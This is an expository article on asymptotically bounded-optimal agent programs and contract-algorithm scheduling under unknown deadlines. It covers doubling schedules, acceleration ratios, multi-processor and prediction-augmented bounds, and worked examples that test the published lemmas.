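The value functions form a family if they differ only in how value depends on time. All of them must rank the possible actions in the same order at every moment. Sorting mail satisfies this condition, because the right bin is better than the wrong one however long the machine takes to choose. Choosing how to get to the station violates it, because walking is better than a taxi when there is an hour to spare, since it is free, but only the taxi arrives in time when there are ten minutes. When the ranking stays fixed, a designer can separate the quality of an action from the value lost to delay in choosing it.

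Russell and Subramanian get one family by varying the penalty per second and another by varying the probabilities of different deadlines. The two also form a single larger family, since both use the same measure of action quality.

Their Definition 15 calls a program *universally ABO* in E on M for a family of value functions if it is ABO in E on M for every one of them. It therefore has to compete with programs built specially for each value function. The definition allows k and n0 to differ between value functions, so k could grow without limit across the family. With their construction, they aim for the stronger result of a single k for the whole family.

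### Runs of doubling length

The construction comes from *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991), which solved a similar problem for *contract algorithms*. A contract algorithm must be told its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped earlier. *Contract Scheduling with Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali) gives the example of dynamic programming, which fills in a table of partial results and whose output may be worthless if time runs out before the table is complete. An *interruptible algorithm* can be stopped at any moment and will return its best answer so far. Hill climbing is interruptible because it always holds a complete solution, which it improves in small steps.

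Russell and Zilberstein turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly, for 1 unit of time, then 2, then 4, then 8 and so on. If interrupted, the program returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

Suppose the interruption comes after 14 units. The runs of 1, 2 and 4 units were finished by time 7, and the run of 8 units won't end until time 15, so the program returns the answer from the 4-unit run. An algorithm that had known the deadline could have used all 14 units for a single run, which is 14/4 = 3.5 times as long.

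A slightly later interruption would have been worse. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, prove that the worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because until then the clock keeps going while the longest finished run stays the same. So it is enough to check those moments. All the runs up to and including the one of length 2^(i+1) take

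1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(i+1) = 2^(i+2) − 1

units. Just before this time, the longest finished run is the previous one, of length 2^i. The ratio is therefore almost

(2^(i+2) − 1) / 2^i = 4 − 1/2^i.

The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run is 3.75 just before the 8-unit run ends and 3.875 just before the 16-unit run ends. Just before each later run ends, the ratio is closer to 4, but it never reaches 4. Once the 1-unit run is complete, the longest finished run is therefore always more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

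Researchers call the worst-case ratio the *acceleration ratio* of the schedule. Angelopoulos and Kamali interpret it as a processor speed. On a processor four times faster, the schedule does at least as well as an algorithm that knew the deadline and ran once on the original processor. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al., 1999) showed how to sequence the runs optimally, and no schedule on one processor has a ratio below 4.

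The run lengths have to grow by multiplication. If they were 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, then just before the run of length 101 ended, about 5,151 units of time would have passed and the longest finished run would be 100 units. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run would already be above 51 and would keep rising, so no constant speedup could make up for it.

To get a universal agent program, Russell and Subramanian replace the contract runs with agent programs. They choose a time ε shorter than any program needs to do anything at all. For each j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, they take a program l_j that is ABO for a fixed deadline at 2^j·ε. The universal program runs these in order, with a test after each to decide whether to stop:

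l_U = [l_0 · l_1 · l_2 · …].

The machine must be able to run one program after another and to return an answer if a condition holds. It also needs a null program, Λ, for deadlines too short for anything else.

The list is infinite, but the deadlines grow so fast that a designer needs few programs in practice. If ε is a millisecond, the first 41 programs cover every deadline up to about 35 years. A program that is ABO for some deadline may keep running after that deadline, because nothing it does then affects its value. Inside l_U it would delay all the later programs, so the designer has to cut each run off.

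### What the lemma requires of the constants

The proof that this works uses *performance profiles*. A program's performance profile gives the quality of the answer it would return if stopped at time t, as a function of t. Write Q*(t, l, M, n, E) for the lowest such quality in any environment of complexity n. Each program l_j is ABO for its own deadline with its own constants k_j and n_j. Russell and Subramanian's Lemma 6 states that if l_i is ABO for some value function in the family, then at every time t

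Q*(t, l_U, kM, n, E) ≥ Q*(t, l_i, M, n, E),

provided that k ≥ 4 max k_j and n > max n_j, where the maxima cover all the programs in the list.

They refer to the 1991 paper for the proof, and the argument is short. Pick a time t, and let 2^j·ε be the earliest deadline in the list that is not before t. On a machine k_j times faster than M, the program l_j does at least as well by its deadline as any program on M does by time t. Let K be the largest of the k_j. In seconds of M's computing, run j needs at most K·2^j·ε, and runs 0 to j together need less than K·2^(j+1)·ε. The previous deadline in the list, 2^(j−1)·ε, was before t, so this total is less than 4Kt. A machine 4K times faster than M therefore finishes all these runs before time t. (If t is so early that j = 0, no program has produced anything yet.)

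The factor of 4 compensates for not knowing the deadline, and K compensates for any weakness in the programs on the list. If each l_j needs a machine three times faster to match competing programs, then K = 3 and the lemma gives k = 4 × 3 = 12.

But an infinite list of numbers may have no largest member. If k_j were j + 1, every program in the list would be ABO for its own deadline, and the lemma would still give no k. Read carefully, the lemma therefore requires one bound that covers all the k_j and another that covers all the n_j. Russell and Subramanian don't mention this condition.

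The bound on the n_j matters because, as in the earlier sorting example, even the idle program is worst-case ABO for each fixed deadline. With k = 1, it qualifies for a one-second deadline with n0 = 1,000,000, for a two-second deadline with n0 = 2,000,000, and so on. Without the bound, the construction could therefore use the idle program for every deadline, and the resulting l_U would never do anything. That l_U is not ABO when a correct list is worth 1/T, since any working sorter then scores more than zero.

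This example is consistent with the lemma only because the n_j double from one deadline to the next and have no maximum. If we stop the deadlines at 35 years, the maximum is about 10¹⁵ items, and the lemma then covers only lists too long for M to sort within any of the deadlines. By contrast, among programs that sort by comparing items, mergesort is ABO for every deadline with the same constants, k = 128 and n0 = 1, so the lemma gives a useful claim with k = 512. A designer who wants a universal program should therefore look for l_j whose constants don't depend on the deadline.

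### Stopping at a signal

Lemma 6 compares the answers that programs have ready at time t, but it doesn't specify when l_U should act on its answer. The easiest case is a deadline that comes at a random time but with a signal. Russell and Subramanian call this signal a *herald*, a term they take from Dean and Boddy. In their model of a mail sorter, the herald is the arrival of the next letter. An agent that responds to the herald at once still meets the deadline.

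According to Theorem 10, l_U is universally ABO for such deadlines if it stops when the herald arrives. It needs no information about how likely each deadline is. Whatever the deadline, l_U on the faster machine has an answer at least as good as the rival program's on M, so its average answer quality over all the deadlines should be at least as good.

This last step is sound for the average-case definition, and also if all environments of the same size are equally hard. For the worst-case definition, Lemma 6 alone is not enough. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and the deadline is equally likely to be early or late. A rival program's value on A is 0.5 at either deadline. Its value on B is 0 at the early deadline and 1 at the late one, so its expected value is 0.5 on both inputs. Its worst-case value is 0 at the early deadline and 0.5 at the late one. A program with exactly those values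 on both inputs matches the rival's worst case at each deadline, but its expected value is only 0.25. An even faster machine may close the gap in a particular case, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

Russell and Subramanian leave out deadlines that come without a herald. They describe an agent facing one as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". A researcher who keeps polishing a paper and risks being scooped is in a similar position.

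### Three rules and an unknown deadline

The three decision procedures from the toy case illustrate the construction's overhead. Russell and Subramanian call them rules r1 (2 seconds, worth 0.2), r2 (5 seconds, 0.5) and r3 (7 seconds, 0.7). A program is a sequence of rules, and when the herald arrives, the machine carries out the best action that any completed rule has recommended. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds.

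A program's value is then the area under its performance profile, divided by 10. The sequence r1r2 has nothing to offer for the first 2 seconds, an action worth 0.2 from then until 7 seconds, and one worth 0.5 for the last 3 seconds. Its value is

(0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 3) / 10 = 0.25.

No sequence of these rules does better on M. Running r2 alone does equally well, because it has an action worth 0.5 for the last 5 seconds.

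To build the universal program, Russell and Subramanian set ε to 1 second, so the deadlines are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No rule finishes within 1 second, so l_0 is the null program, Λ. The best rule is r1 for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and r3 for deadlines of 8 seconds or more. The universal program is therefore [Λ, r1, r1, r3, …]. On M, its rules finish after 2, 4 and 11 seconds, and r3 is always too late.

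| Program and machine | Action worth 0.2 from | Action worth 0.5 from | Action worth 0.7 from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1r2 on M | 2 s | 7 s | never | 0.25 |
| r2 on M | never | 5 s | never | 0.25 |
| Universal program on M | 2 s | never | 11 s (too late) | 0.16 |
| Universal program on 4M | 0.5 s | never | 2.75 s | 0.5525 |
| r3 on 4M | never | never | 1.75 s | 0.5775 |

On a machine k times faster than M, r1 first finishes at 2/k seconds and r3 at 11/k. As long as k is at least 1.1, r3 can finish within the 10 seconds, and the universal program's value is

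[0.2 × 9/k + 0.7 × (10 − 11/k)] / 10 = 0.7 − 0.59/k.

This reaches 0.25 at k = 0.59/0.45, or about 1.31. For this distribution of deadlines, a machine about 31 per cent faster makes up for not knowing the distribution.

A program can do as well as another on average and still do worse at some deadlines. When k is 1.31, the universal program finishes r3 at about 8.4 seconds, but r1r2 on M has an action worth 0.5 at 7 seconds, so r1r2 does better if the deadline falls between those times. The universal program does at least as well as r1r2 at every deadline once 11/k is at most 7, which requires k to be at least 11/7, or about 1.57. To do the same against r2 alone, it needs k = 11/5 = 2.2, because r2 is ready at 5 seconds. At that speed it also does at least as well as every other sequence of the three rules at every deadline. Russell and Subramanian draw the profiles for k = 4, the speed at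 which Lemma 6 guarantees the result for any set of rules with fixed running times.

The definition compares the universal program's 0.5525 on 4M with the 0.25 possible on M, and most of that difference comes from the hardware. Someone who owned the faster machine and knew the distribution could run r3 alone and score 0.5775. The universal program scores only about 4 per cent less, entirely because its second run of r1 delays r3 by half a second and improves nothing. On M itself, the universal program scores 0.16, which is 36 per cent below the possible 0.25.

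These figures also depend on ε. Russell and Subramanian require only that ε be shorter than the fastest rule's running time, so it could be 1.25 seconds instead of 1. The deadlines are then 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds, and the universal program becomes [Λ, r1, r2, r3, …]. It earns 0.25 on M, the most any program can, and 0.5675 on 4M. When ε is 1 second, the program omits r2 because no deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds.

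### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian also tried the construction on a simulated mail-sorting machine. Its rules are neural networks that read the postcode on a letter, and larger networks are slower but more accurate. Russell and Subramanian assume that a network running for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and they set λ to 0.2. The machine scores 1 for putting a letter in the right bin and 0 for putting it in the wrong one. If the next letter arrives before any network has finished, the machine sends the current letter to a reject bin.

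Russell and Subramanian varied the mean time between letters, with arrivals following a Poisson distribution. For each setting, they worked out the bounded-optimal sequence of networks for M and compared it with the universal program on 4M. The universal program had higher throughput and accuracy over the whole range. The journal version plots both, with mean arrival times labeled from 5 to 40.

The simulation's result was certain in advance. In this model a network's running time and accuracy don't depend on the letter, so the best network for each fixed deadline has k_j = 1, and Lemma 6 guarantees that the universal program on 4M is at least as good as that network. The simulation illustrates the lemma, but it can't measure how much worse the universal program performs than a specialised one on the same hardware. Measuring that would require running the universal program on M or the bounded-optimal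 sequences on 4M.

The accuracy formula allows a rough check. Suppose there are networks for every whole number of seconds from 1 to 40, and the next letter arrives after 10 seconds. On M, the universal program has then finished its 1-, 2- and 4-second networks and is still running the 8-second one. On 4M, it has had the equivalent of 40 seconds on M, enough to finish the 16-second network. A program that knew the deadline would have run a single network for all 10 seconds.

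| Probability of a correct reading | On M | On 4M |
|---|---|---|
| Universal program | 0.551 | 0.959 |
| Program that knew the deadline | 0.865 | 0.9997 |

The universal program on 4M beats the informed program on M, as the lemma implies, but the informed program does better when both run on the same machine. The universal program's disadvantage is serious on M and small on 4M, because with λ at 0.2 accuracy hardly improves after the first 15 or 20 seconds of computing. An office that already has more computing power than it needs would lose little by using the universal program.

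### Stopping at an aspiration level

Keeping a taxi waiting costs money steadily, and no signal ever arrives to end the deliberation. If l_U simply kept going, it would run up costs forever. Russell and Subramanian's remedy is to give it an *aspiration level* from outside, a quality at which it should stop. The term comes from Simon's work on satisficing. For a value function V_i, the level is

Q_i*(t_i, l_i, M, n, E),

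the lowest quality that l_i, a program that is ABO for V_i, has achieved on M by the time t_i at which it acts. After each run, l_U checks whether its answer is at least this good, and if so it stops. By Lemma 6 this happens no later than t_i. According to Theorem 9, l_U with "a suitable aspiration level" is universally ABO wherever value depends on time in a known, non-random way.

The three rules show why the aspiration level has to come from outside the program. If each second subtracts 0.05 from utility, the best program on M runs r3 for a net utility of 0.35, as before, so the aspiration level is 0.7. On 4M, the universal program [Λ, r1, r1, r3, …] reaches that level after 2.75 seconds, for a net utility of about 0.56. If each second instead subtracts 0.5, every rule on M loses more utility to time than it gains, so the best program does nothing and its net utility is 0. The aspiration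 level is then 0, and the universal program stops at once. With the old level of 0.7, it would run r3 and end with a net utility of about −0.68.

No single level works for both costs on 4M. Definition 15 allows k to depend on the value function, so one could keep the level at 0.7 and use a faster machine. At a cost of 0.5 per second, a k of about 7.9 would be enough. But the required k grows in proportion to the cost, so no one machine would be fast enough for the whole family.

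The universal program receives only one number, the level, for each value function and each size n. It doesn't need to know the cost per second or the time t_i. But to work out the level, somebody must know the value function, find a program that is ABO for it, determine when that program acts, and measure its worst answer at that size. The universal program was supposed to make this work unnecessary. The work is easy in Russell and Subramanian's simple machine, where one picks the rule with the highest quality net of its time cost. For a larger class of programs, it may be the hardest part of the design. Only the code remains universal. When the time cost changes, the code stays the same and just the level has to be revised.

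The word "suitable" in the theorem also covers some conditions:

- The program l_i must already be good on M. If it is ABO only because it catches up on a faster machine, its quality on M may be lower than a rival's, and l_U could stop too soon.
- Acting early must never reduce the value. Russell and Subramanian mention a starter's pistol as the opposite of a deadline. A runner who leaves before the shot gains nothing from being quick, and a program that stops as soon as its answer is good enough would make the same mistake.
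- The program must be able to tell how good its answer is. A sorting program can check whether its list is in order, but a chess program has no comparable test for a move.

*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) treats the decision to stop as a separate task for a monitor, a part of the system that controls how long the other parts run. The monitor uses a performance profile to predict how much more thinking would improve the answer, and a model of the environment to predict how much harm the delay would do. Zilberstein asks the designer, among other questions, whether the monitor can observe the actual quality of intermediate results.

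If both predictions are certain, the monitor can fix all the running times before the system starts. An aspiration level works under similar conditions, because it is computed in advance from one value function. If the taxi driver doubles the fare halfway through, the level is out of date, and l_U cannot revise it. For robots in rapidly changing surroundings, Zilberstein recommends a monitor that keeps setting the running times while the system runs.

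## How small the speed factor can be made

Lemma 6 gives a speed factor of 4K, where the 4 is there because the deadline is unknown. Researchers have calculated exactly how much extra speed an unknown deadline requires for any number of processors, and how much less is needed when the designer has some information about the deadline. They take the contract algorithm as given, so their results don't reduce K. For mergesort, knowing the deadline exactly would remove the 4, but K would still be 128.

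### The acceleration ratio defined

Let X be a schedule that runs a contract algorithm for x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on units of time. Write ℓ(X, T) for the length of the longest run finished by time T. Angelopoulos and Kamali define the acceleration ratio of X as

acc(X) = sup T / ℓ(X, T), taken over all stopping times T,

where "sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. They assume that the stop comes after the first unit of time, because otherwise no schedule would have a finite ratio.

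In the earlier example of doubling runs stopped at time 14, ℓ(X, 14) = 4 and the ratio is 14/4, or 3.5.

This definition leaves out the quality of the answers. Bernstein and colleagues use quality to define the acceleration ratio, which is the smallest r such that, for every contract algorithm, stopping the schedule at time t gives an answer at least as good as a single run of length t/r. The two definitions agree because a longer run never gives a worse answer, and because the quality of some algorithm's answer might be exactly proportional to its running time. A particular algorithm may need a smaller speedup. In the toy case with three rules, a speedup of 2.2 was enough at every deadline because extra time often did not improve the answer.

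Suppose now that each run is b times as long as the one before, for some b above 1. Take the moment just before a run ends, and measure time in multiples of the longest finished run. The unfinished run has taken b of these units. The finished runs have taken 1 + 1/b + 1/b² and so on, which adds up to almost b/(b − 1) once there have been many of them. The acceleration ratio is therefore

b + b/(b − 1) = b²/(b − 1).

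This expression also equals 2 + (b − 1) + 1/(b − 1). A positive number and its reciprocal add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only if the number is 1. The lowest possible ratio is therefore 4, at b = 2.

| Growth factor b | Time on the unfinished run | Time on finished runs | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
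| 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 11.1 |

Any b from 1.5 to 3 keeps the ratio at 4.5 or below, so the exact value matters little within that range. If b is much smaller, such as 1.1, the program spends most of its time on short runs that slightly longer ones soon replace, and if b is much larger, such as 10, it spends most of its time on a run that may never finish.

### Why no schedule on one processor beats 4

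Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved that no pattern of run lengths can bring the speed factor below 4, even if the lengths don't grow by a fixed factor. Bernstein and colleagues later proved a more general theorem, and for a single processor the idea of their proof can be explained in a few lines.

We can assume that every run is longer than the one before. A run that is no longer than an earlier one adds nothing, and leaving it out lets the later runs end sooner. Write S_k for the total length of the first k runs, so that run k ends at time S_k. If the schedule has acceleration ratio r, then just before run k + 1 ends, the elapsed time is almost S_(k+1) and the longest finished run is x_k. Therefore

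S_(k+1) ≤ r · x_k = r · (S_k − S_(k−1)).

Let g_k = S_k / S_(k−1), the factor by which run k increases the total. Dividing the inequality by S_k gives

g_(k+1) ≤ r · (1 − 1/g_k).

For any positive g, 1 − 1/g is at most g/4, because (g − 2)² is never negative. It follows that

g_(k+1) ≤ (r/4) · g_k.

If r were below 4, the growth factor would shrink by at least a fixed proportion with every run and eventually fall below 1. But the total can't get smaller when the program adds a run, so r must be at least 4.

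The lower bound of 4 applies only if there is no limit on the stopping time. If a designer aims for a factor of 3.6 and the first run lasts 1 unit, the second must end by time 3.6, so it can last 2.6 units. If every later run is as long as the target allows, the next lengths are about 5.8, 11.4, 20.2, 31.8 and 41.8. The eighth run would have to end by time 150.5, which leaves it only 35.9 units, so it would be shorter than the seventh and therefore useless. A designer who knows that the stop will come before time 150 can still achieve 3.6 with this schedule.

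The bound also assumes that every run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues point out that some algorithms can save information from one run to speed up the next. For such an algorithm, the required speed factor is at most 4 and may be smaller.

The same mathematics applies to a robot on a straight road looking for an object at an unknown distance to its left or right. The robot walks x₁ units one way, then x₂ units the other way, and so on, returning to its starting point after each trip. In the worst case, the object lies just beyond the point where the robot turned round on trip k. The robot then finds it two trips later, after walking 2S_(k+1) units on the first k + 1 trips and about x_k units on the last. In total it has walked up to 1 + 2r times the distance to the object. With r = 4 this factor is 9, which Baeza-Yates, Culberson and Rawlins showed in 1993 to be the best possible.

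### Several processors and several problems

A designer with m equally fast processors can run several contracts side by side. Bernstein and colleagues hand out the runs to the processors in turn and make each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before. The acceleration ratio is then

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m,

and they prove that no schedule on m processors has a lower one. For m = 1 the formula gives 2²/1 = 4, as it should. With two processors, each run is √3 times as long as the previous one. One processor runs for 1, 3 and 9 units, the other for about 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6, and the ratio is about 2.60.

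The ratio approaches 1 as m increases, so with enough processors, each needs to be only slightly faster than the original to handle an unknown deadline. But the total computing power needed increases. Two processors, each 2.6 times as fast as the original, have 5.2 times its computing power, while a single processor needs only 4 times. Extra processors help a designer who can't buy a single processor that is fast enough.

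A program may also have several problems to work on at once. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, give the example of an automated trading program that runs long simulations to price financial instruments. When the bid price of one stock changes, the program must decide at once whether to buy, sell or hold. It knows neither when this will happen nor which stock it will be. They compare it with an ideal program that knows both and spends all its time on a single contract for the right stock. For n problems on m processors, the lowest possible ratio is

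(n/m) · ((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m).

With n = 1 this is the formula of Bernstein and colleagues, and with n = m = 1 it again gives 4.

| Problems (n) | 1 processor | 2 processors | 4 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.60 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 4.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 9.48 | 5.38 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 12.21 | 6.75 | 4.00 |

The ratio depends only on n/m, the number of problems per processor. When there are as many processors as problems, the ratio is 4, and the designer can achieve it by giving each problem its own processor and making each run twice as long as the one before.

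For two stocks on one processor, an obvious schedule is to run each length once for each stock, then double the length. This has a ratio of 8. The best schedule alternates between the stocks and makes each run 1.5 times as long as the one before: 1 unit for the first stock, 1.5 for the second, 2.25 for the first, and so on. Its ratio is 6.75. With ten stocks on one processor, the best schedule has a ratio of 28.5.

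Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein found the general formula in 2003, but they could prove it optimal only among schedules that take the problems in strict rotation and keep lengthening the runs. López-Ortiz and colleagues removed this restriction with an argument about swapping labels. Suppose the longest finished runs are 2 units for stock A and 4 units for stock B, and the next runs end at time 12 for B and time 20 for A. Just before those runs end, the ratios of elapsed time to longest finished run are 12/4 = 3 for B and 20/2 = 10 for A. If we exchange the two stocks' labels on all later runs, A's next run ends at time 12 and B's at time 20. The ratios become 12/2 = 6 for A and 20/4 = 5 for B, so the worse of the two falls from 10 to 6. Repeated swaps bring any schedule close to a rotation without raising its ratio. The formula then follows from a known theorem about geometric sequences.

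All these ratios assume that the stop comes at the worst moment. López-Ortiz and colleagues also analyse stops at uniformly random times. For plain doubling on one processor, the ratio rises steadily from about 2 just after one run ends to about 4 just before the next ends, so it averages about 3 over that interval.

### Soft deadlines and predicted ones

In 2008, Angelopoulos, López-Ortiz and Hamel studied soft deadlines, which give the system a grace period in which it may finish its current run. In the doubling schedule stopped at time 14, one extra unit of time would let the 8-unit run finish, and the ratio would be 15/8 instead of 3.5.

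In other cases the designer has some idea when the stop will come. Angelopoulos and Kamali mention a medical diagnostic system that doctors will probably consult just before a scheduled operation. If the predicted time is 14, the designer can multiply the length of every run in the doubling schedule by 14/15. The fourth run is then about 7.5 units long instead of 8 and ends at time 14, for a ratio of 1.875. Scaling the schedule doesn't change its worst-case ratio, so the ratio still can't exceed 4 if the prediction is wrong. As the predicted time grows, the ratio for a correct prediction approaches 2. In the long run, no schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 can guarantee a ratio below 2.

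Researchers call a schedule's ratio under a correct prediction its *consistency* and its ratio under an arbitrarily bad prediction its *robustness*. Faster growth improves consistency but worsens robustness. When a run ends, the program has spent time only on finished runs, so the ratio is b/(b − 1). The worst-case ratio is b²/(b − 1), as before.

| Growth factor b | Ratio if the prediction is right | Ratio at worst |
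|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3.62 | 1.38 | 5 |
| 4.73 | 1.27 | 6 |
| 8.87 | 1.13 | 10 |

Angelopoulos and Kamali prove that no schedule can improve either ratio in these trade-offs without making the other worse. A designer who accepts a worst-case ratio of 4.5 instead of 4 gets 1.5 instead of 2 when the prediction is right. Beyond that, each improvement requires a much larger increase in the worst-case ratio.

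But schedules that aim to finish exactly at the predicted time are fragile. If the stop in the example comes at 13.99 instead of 14, the fourth run hasn't finished, the longest finished run is about 3.7 units, and the ratio is 3.75. A tiny error has cost almost the whole benefit. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore leave a buffer. If the prediction is off by at most a fraction H, the designer schedules a run to end at (1 − H) times the predicted time. With doubling, the ratio is then at most

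2(1 + H)/(1 − H).

For errors of up to 10 per cent this is 2.44, or 2.22 if the prediction turns out exactly right. When H reaches one third, the formula gives 4, so the prediction no longer improves on the worst case. For H below about 0.101, no schedule that keeps the worst case at 4 has a better guarantee.

They also simulated 1,000 stopping times with random prediction errors of up to 10 per cent. The average ratio was about 2.23 with a 10 per cent buffer, 2.41 with 5 per cent, 2.49 with 20 per cent and 2.85 with 30 per cent. The schedule with the 10 per cent buffer did better than plain doubling at 89 per cent of the stopping times. At the rest, plain doubling happened to have finished a run shortly before.

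Advice can also take the form of answers to n yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stop will fall within a certain set of time intervals. Angelopoulos and Kamali use the answers to choose among 2ⁿ copies of the doubling schedule on different scales, whose runs end at staggered times. A single question, for example, decides between plain doubling and a copy whose runs are all √2 times as long. The right answers pick out the copy with the longest finished run, and the ratio is at most

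2^(1 + 1/2ⁿ).

One question lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.83, two lower it to 2.38, and three to 2.18. These are the lowest values possible with a worst case of 4, but one wrong answer can raise the ratio back to 4. A more cautious method uses n answers to choose among only n copies. If at most a fraction p of the answers are wrong, and p is at most one half, its ratio is at most 2^(1 + 1/n + 2p). With ten answers, one of them wrong, this bound is 2.46.

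### A distribution or several predictions

In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) replace the single predicted stopping time with a probability distribution, which also shows how uncertain the prediction is. They require a worst-case ratio of 4 and prove that only doubling schedules achieve it, so the designer can choose only the scale. This result assumes that a schedule begins with an infinite series of ever shorter runs. If the first run instead lasts 1 unit, other schedules also achieve 4, such as 1, 3, 8, 20, 48 and so on, though the growth factor in this example also approaches 2.

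A schedule can be judged by the expected stopping time divided by the expected length of the longest finished run. For any distribution of stopping times, some scale makes this ratio at most 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. If the scale is picked at random, with its logarithm uniformly distributed between one doubling and the next, the longest run finished by a stopping time T has length T/2^(1+u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. Its average length is T/(4 ln 2). This is true for every T, so over any distribution of stopping times the average length is the expected stopping time divided by 4 ln 2. At least one scale must do as well as this average.

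For some distributions, such as a stopping time between D and 2D with probability density 2D/x², every scale has a ratio of exactly 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. The calculation also shows that a designer who knows nothing about the distribution can get 2.77 by picking the scale at random, as long as the stopping time doesn't depend on the pick. So knowing the distribution helps only if it favours some scales over others. In a test with normally distributed stopping times and a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the mean, the best of four scales had a ratio of about 2.5. If the designer assumes the wrong distribution, the ratio at any stopping time is still at most 4.

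The designer may instead have a list of k possible stopping times, perhaps from k different experts. Suppose the times are 10 and 14. If a run of 5 units ends at time 10, the ratio is 2 at time 10 and 14/5 = 2.8 at time 14. If a run of 7 units ends at time 14, the ratio is 2 at time 14, but at time 10 the longest finished run is 3.5 units, so the ratio is about 2.86. The first schedule is therefore slightly better. If the times were 10 and 20, a run would end at each, and both ratios would be 2.

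The hardest lists are spread evenly between one doubling and the next. For these, the best guarantee is

2^(2 − 1/k),

which is 2 for one prediction, 2.83 for two, 3.36 for four and 3.73 for ten. If the stop comes at a time that isn't on the list, the ratio can be as high as 4. A long list is therefore worth little if the designer has to prepare for every time on it.

### Choosing a schedule for the likely errors

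Angelopoulos and Kamali's buffer protects against the largest error the designer expects, but wastes time when the prediction is nearly right. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) look for a compromise among the doubling schedules, which keeps the worst-case ratio at 4. At each possible stopping time, they measure how far a schedule's ratio exceeds the ideal of 2. They weight this gap by the importance the designer attaches to that time, and choose the scale that minimises either the largest or the average weighted gap.

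A third method uses *conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance. It averages the length of the longest finished run over only the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth, and maximises that average. Counting all outcomes is the same as maximising the expected length, while counting only the very worst gives the buffered schedule again.

In one of the simulations, the prediction could be off by up to 20 per cent, and the weights followed a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The average ratios were as follows.

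| Schedule | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Run ends exactly at the predicted time | 2.96 |
| Run ends 20 per cent early | 2.50 |
| Smallest maximum gap | 2.27 |
| Smallest average gap | 2.27 |
| Best over the worst tenth of outcomes | 2.32 |

The schedule with the smallest average gap ends a run about 10 per cent before the predicted time. This is early enough to finish before most stops, and the run is longer than with the full buffer.

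The article describes the stopping times in this simulation as uniformly distributed, but a uniform distribution cannot produce these averages. With uniform stopping times, every doubling schedule averages at least 2.50, and the schedule with the 20 per cent buffer already achieves that. The published averages match a calculation that uses the bell curve for the probabilities. The newer methods therefore improve on a simple buffer only if large errors are rarer than small ones.

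## Changing the machine and combining programs

Russell and Zilberstein's factor of 4, like every other speed factor so far, compares programs on a single machine M. But Russell and Subramanian write that ABO will give the study of bounded agents "the same degree of theoretical robustness and machine-independence" that asymptotic complexity gives the study of ordinary programs, and they hope to assemble large ABO programs from smaller ones. A designer can achieve machine-independence and combine programs this way, but only under conditions that the definitions don't include.

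### A claim that fails on a faster machine

Suppose the only useful procedure for a task takes 7 seconds on M, its answer is worth 0.7, and the deadline is 6 seconds. Every program on M earns 0, so a program that does nothing is ABO on M with k = 1. On 2M the procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds and earns 0.7. The idle program earns 0 at any speed, so it is not ABO on 2M for any k.

Programs that do useful work can fail in the same way. The toy case has three rules, r1 (2 seconds, worth 0.2), r2 (5 seconds, 0.5) and r3 (7 seconds, 0.7), and the deadline is again at 6 seconds. The program that runs r2 alone is bounded optimal on M, so it is ABO on M with k = 1. It is not ABO on 2M, because another program can run r3 there and earn 0.7, while r2 alone never earns more than 0.5 on a machine of any speed. The program that runs r3 alone misses the deadline on M and earns nothing, but it is ABO on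 M with k = 7/6, because it finishes on time on a machine 7/6 as fast. It is also ABO on 2M, with k = 1.

ABO claims carry over from a faster machine to a slower one. If l is ABO on 2M with factor k, then l on 2kM does at least as well as every program on 2M. The best program on 2M should be at least as good as the best on M, since 2M can simulate M by idling every other tick. So l is ABO on M with factor 2k.

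For classical problems, the claim carries over to both faster and slower machines. Doubling the machine's speed halves every running time, so the inequality T(a, n) ≤ k · T(a′, n) still holds. With a deadline, the claim no longer carries over in both directions, because the deadline stays at 6 seconds when the running times shrink.

### Proving the claim at every speed

A designer who expects to change machines can aim for a stronger claim, namely that l is ABO at every speed with the same k. For every positive s and every rival l′,

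V(l, ksM, E) ≥ V(l′, sM, E).

The worst-case version has V* in place of V and a single n0 for all speeds.

In the toy case, r2 alone fails this test at s = 2. The program that runs r3 alone passes it with k = 3.5. Its hardest comparison is at s = 1/3, where r1 takes exactly 6 seconds and earns 0.2. To earn anything, r3 needs a speed of 7/6, which is 3.5 times as high. Below s = 1/3 no rival earns anything, and above it r3 needs a smaller speedup to match its rivals.

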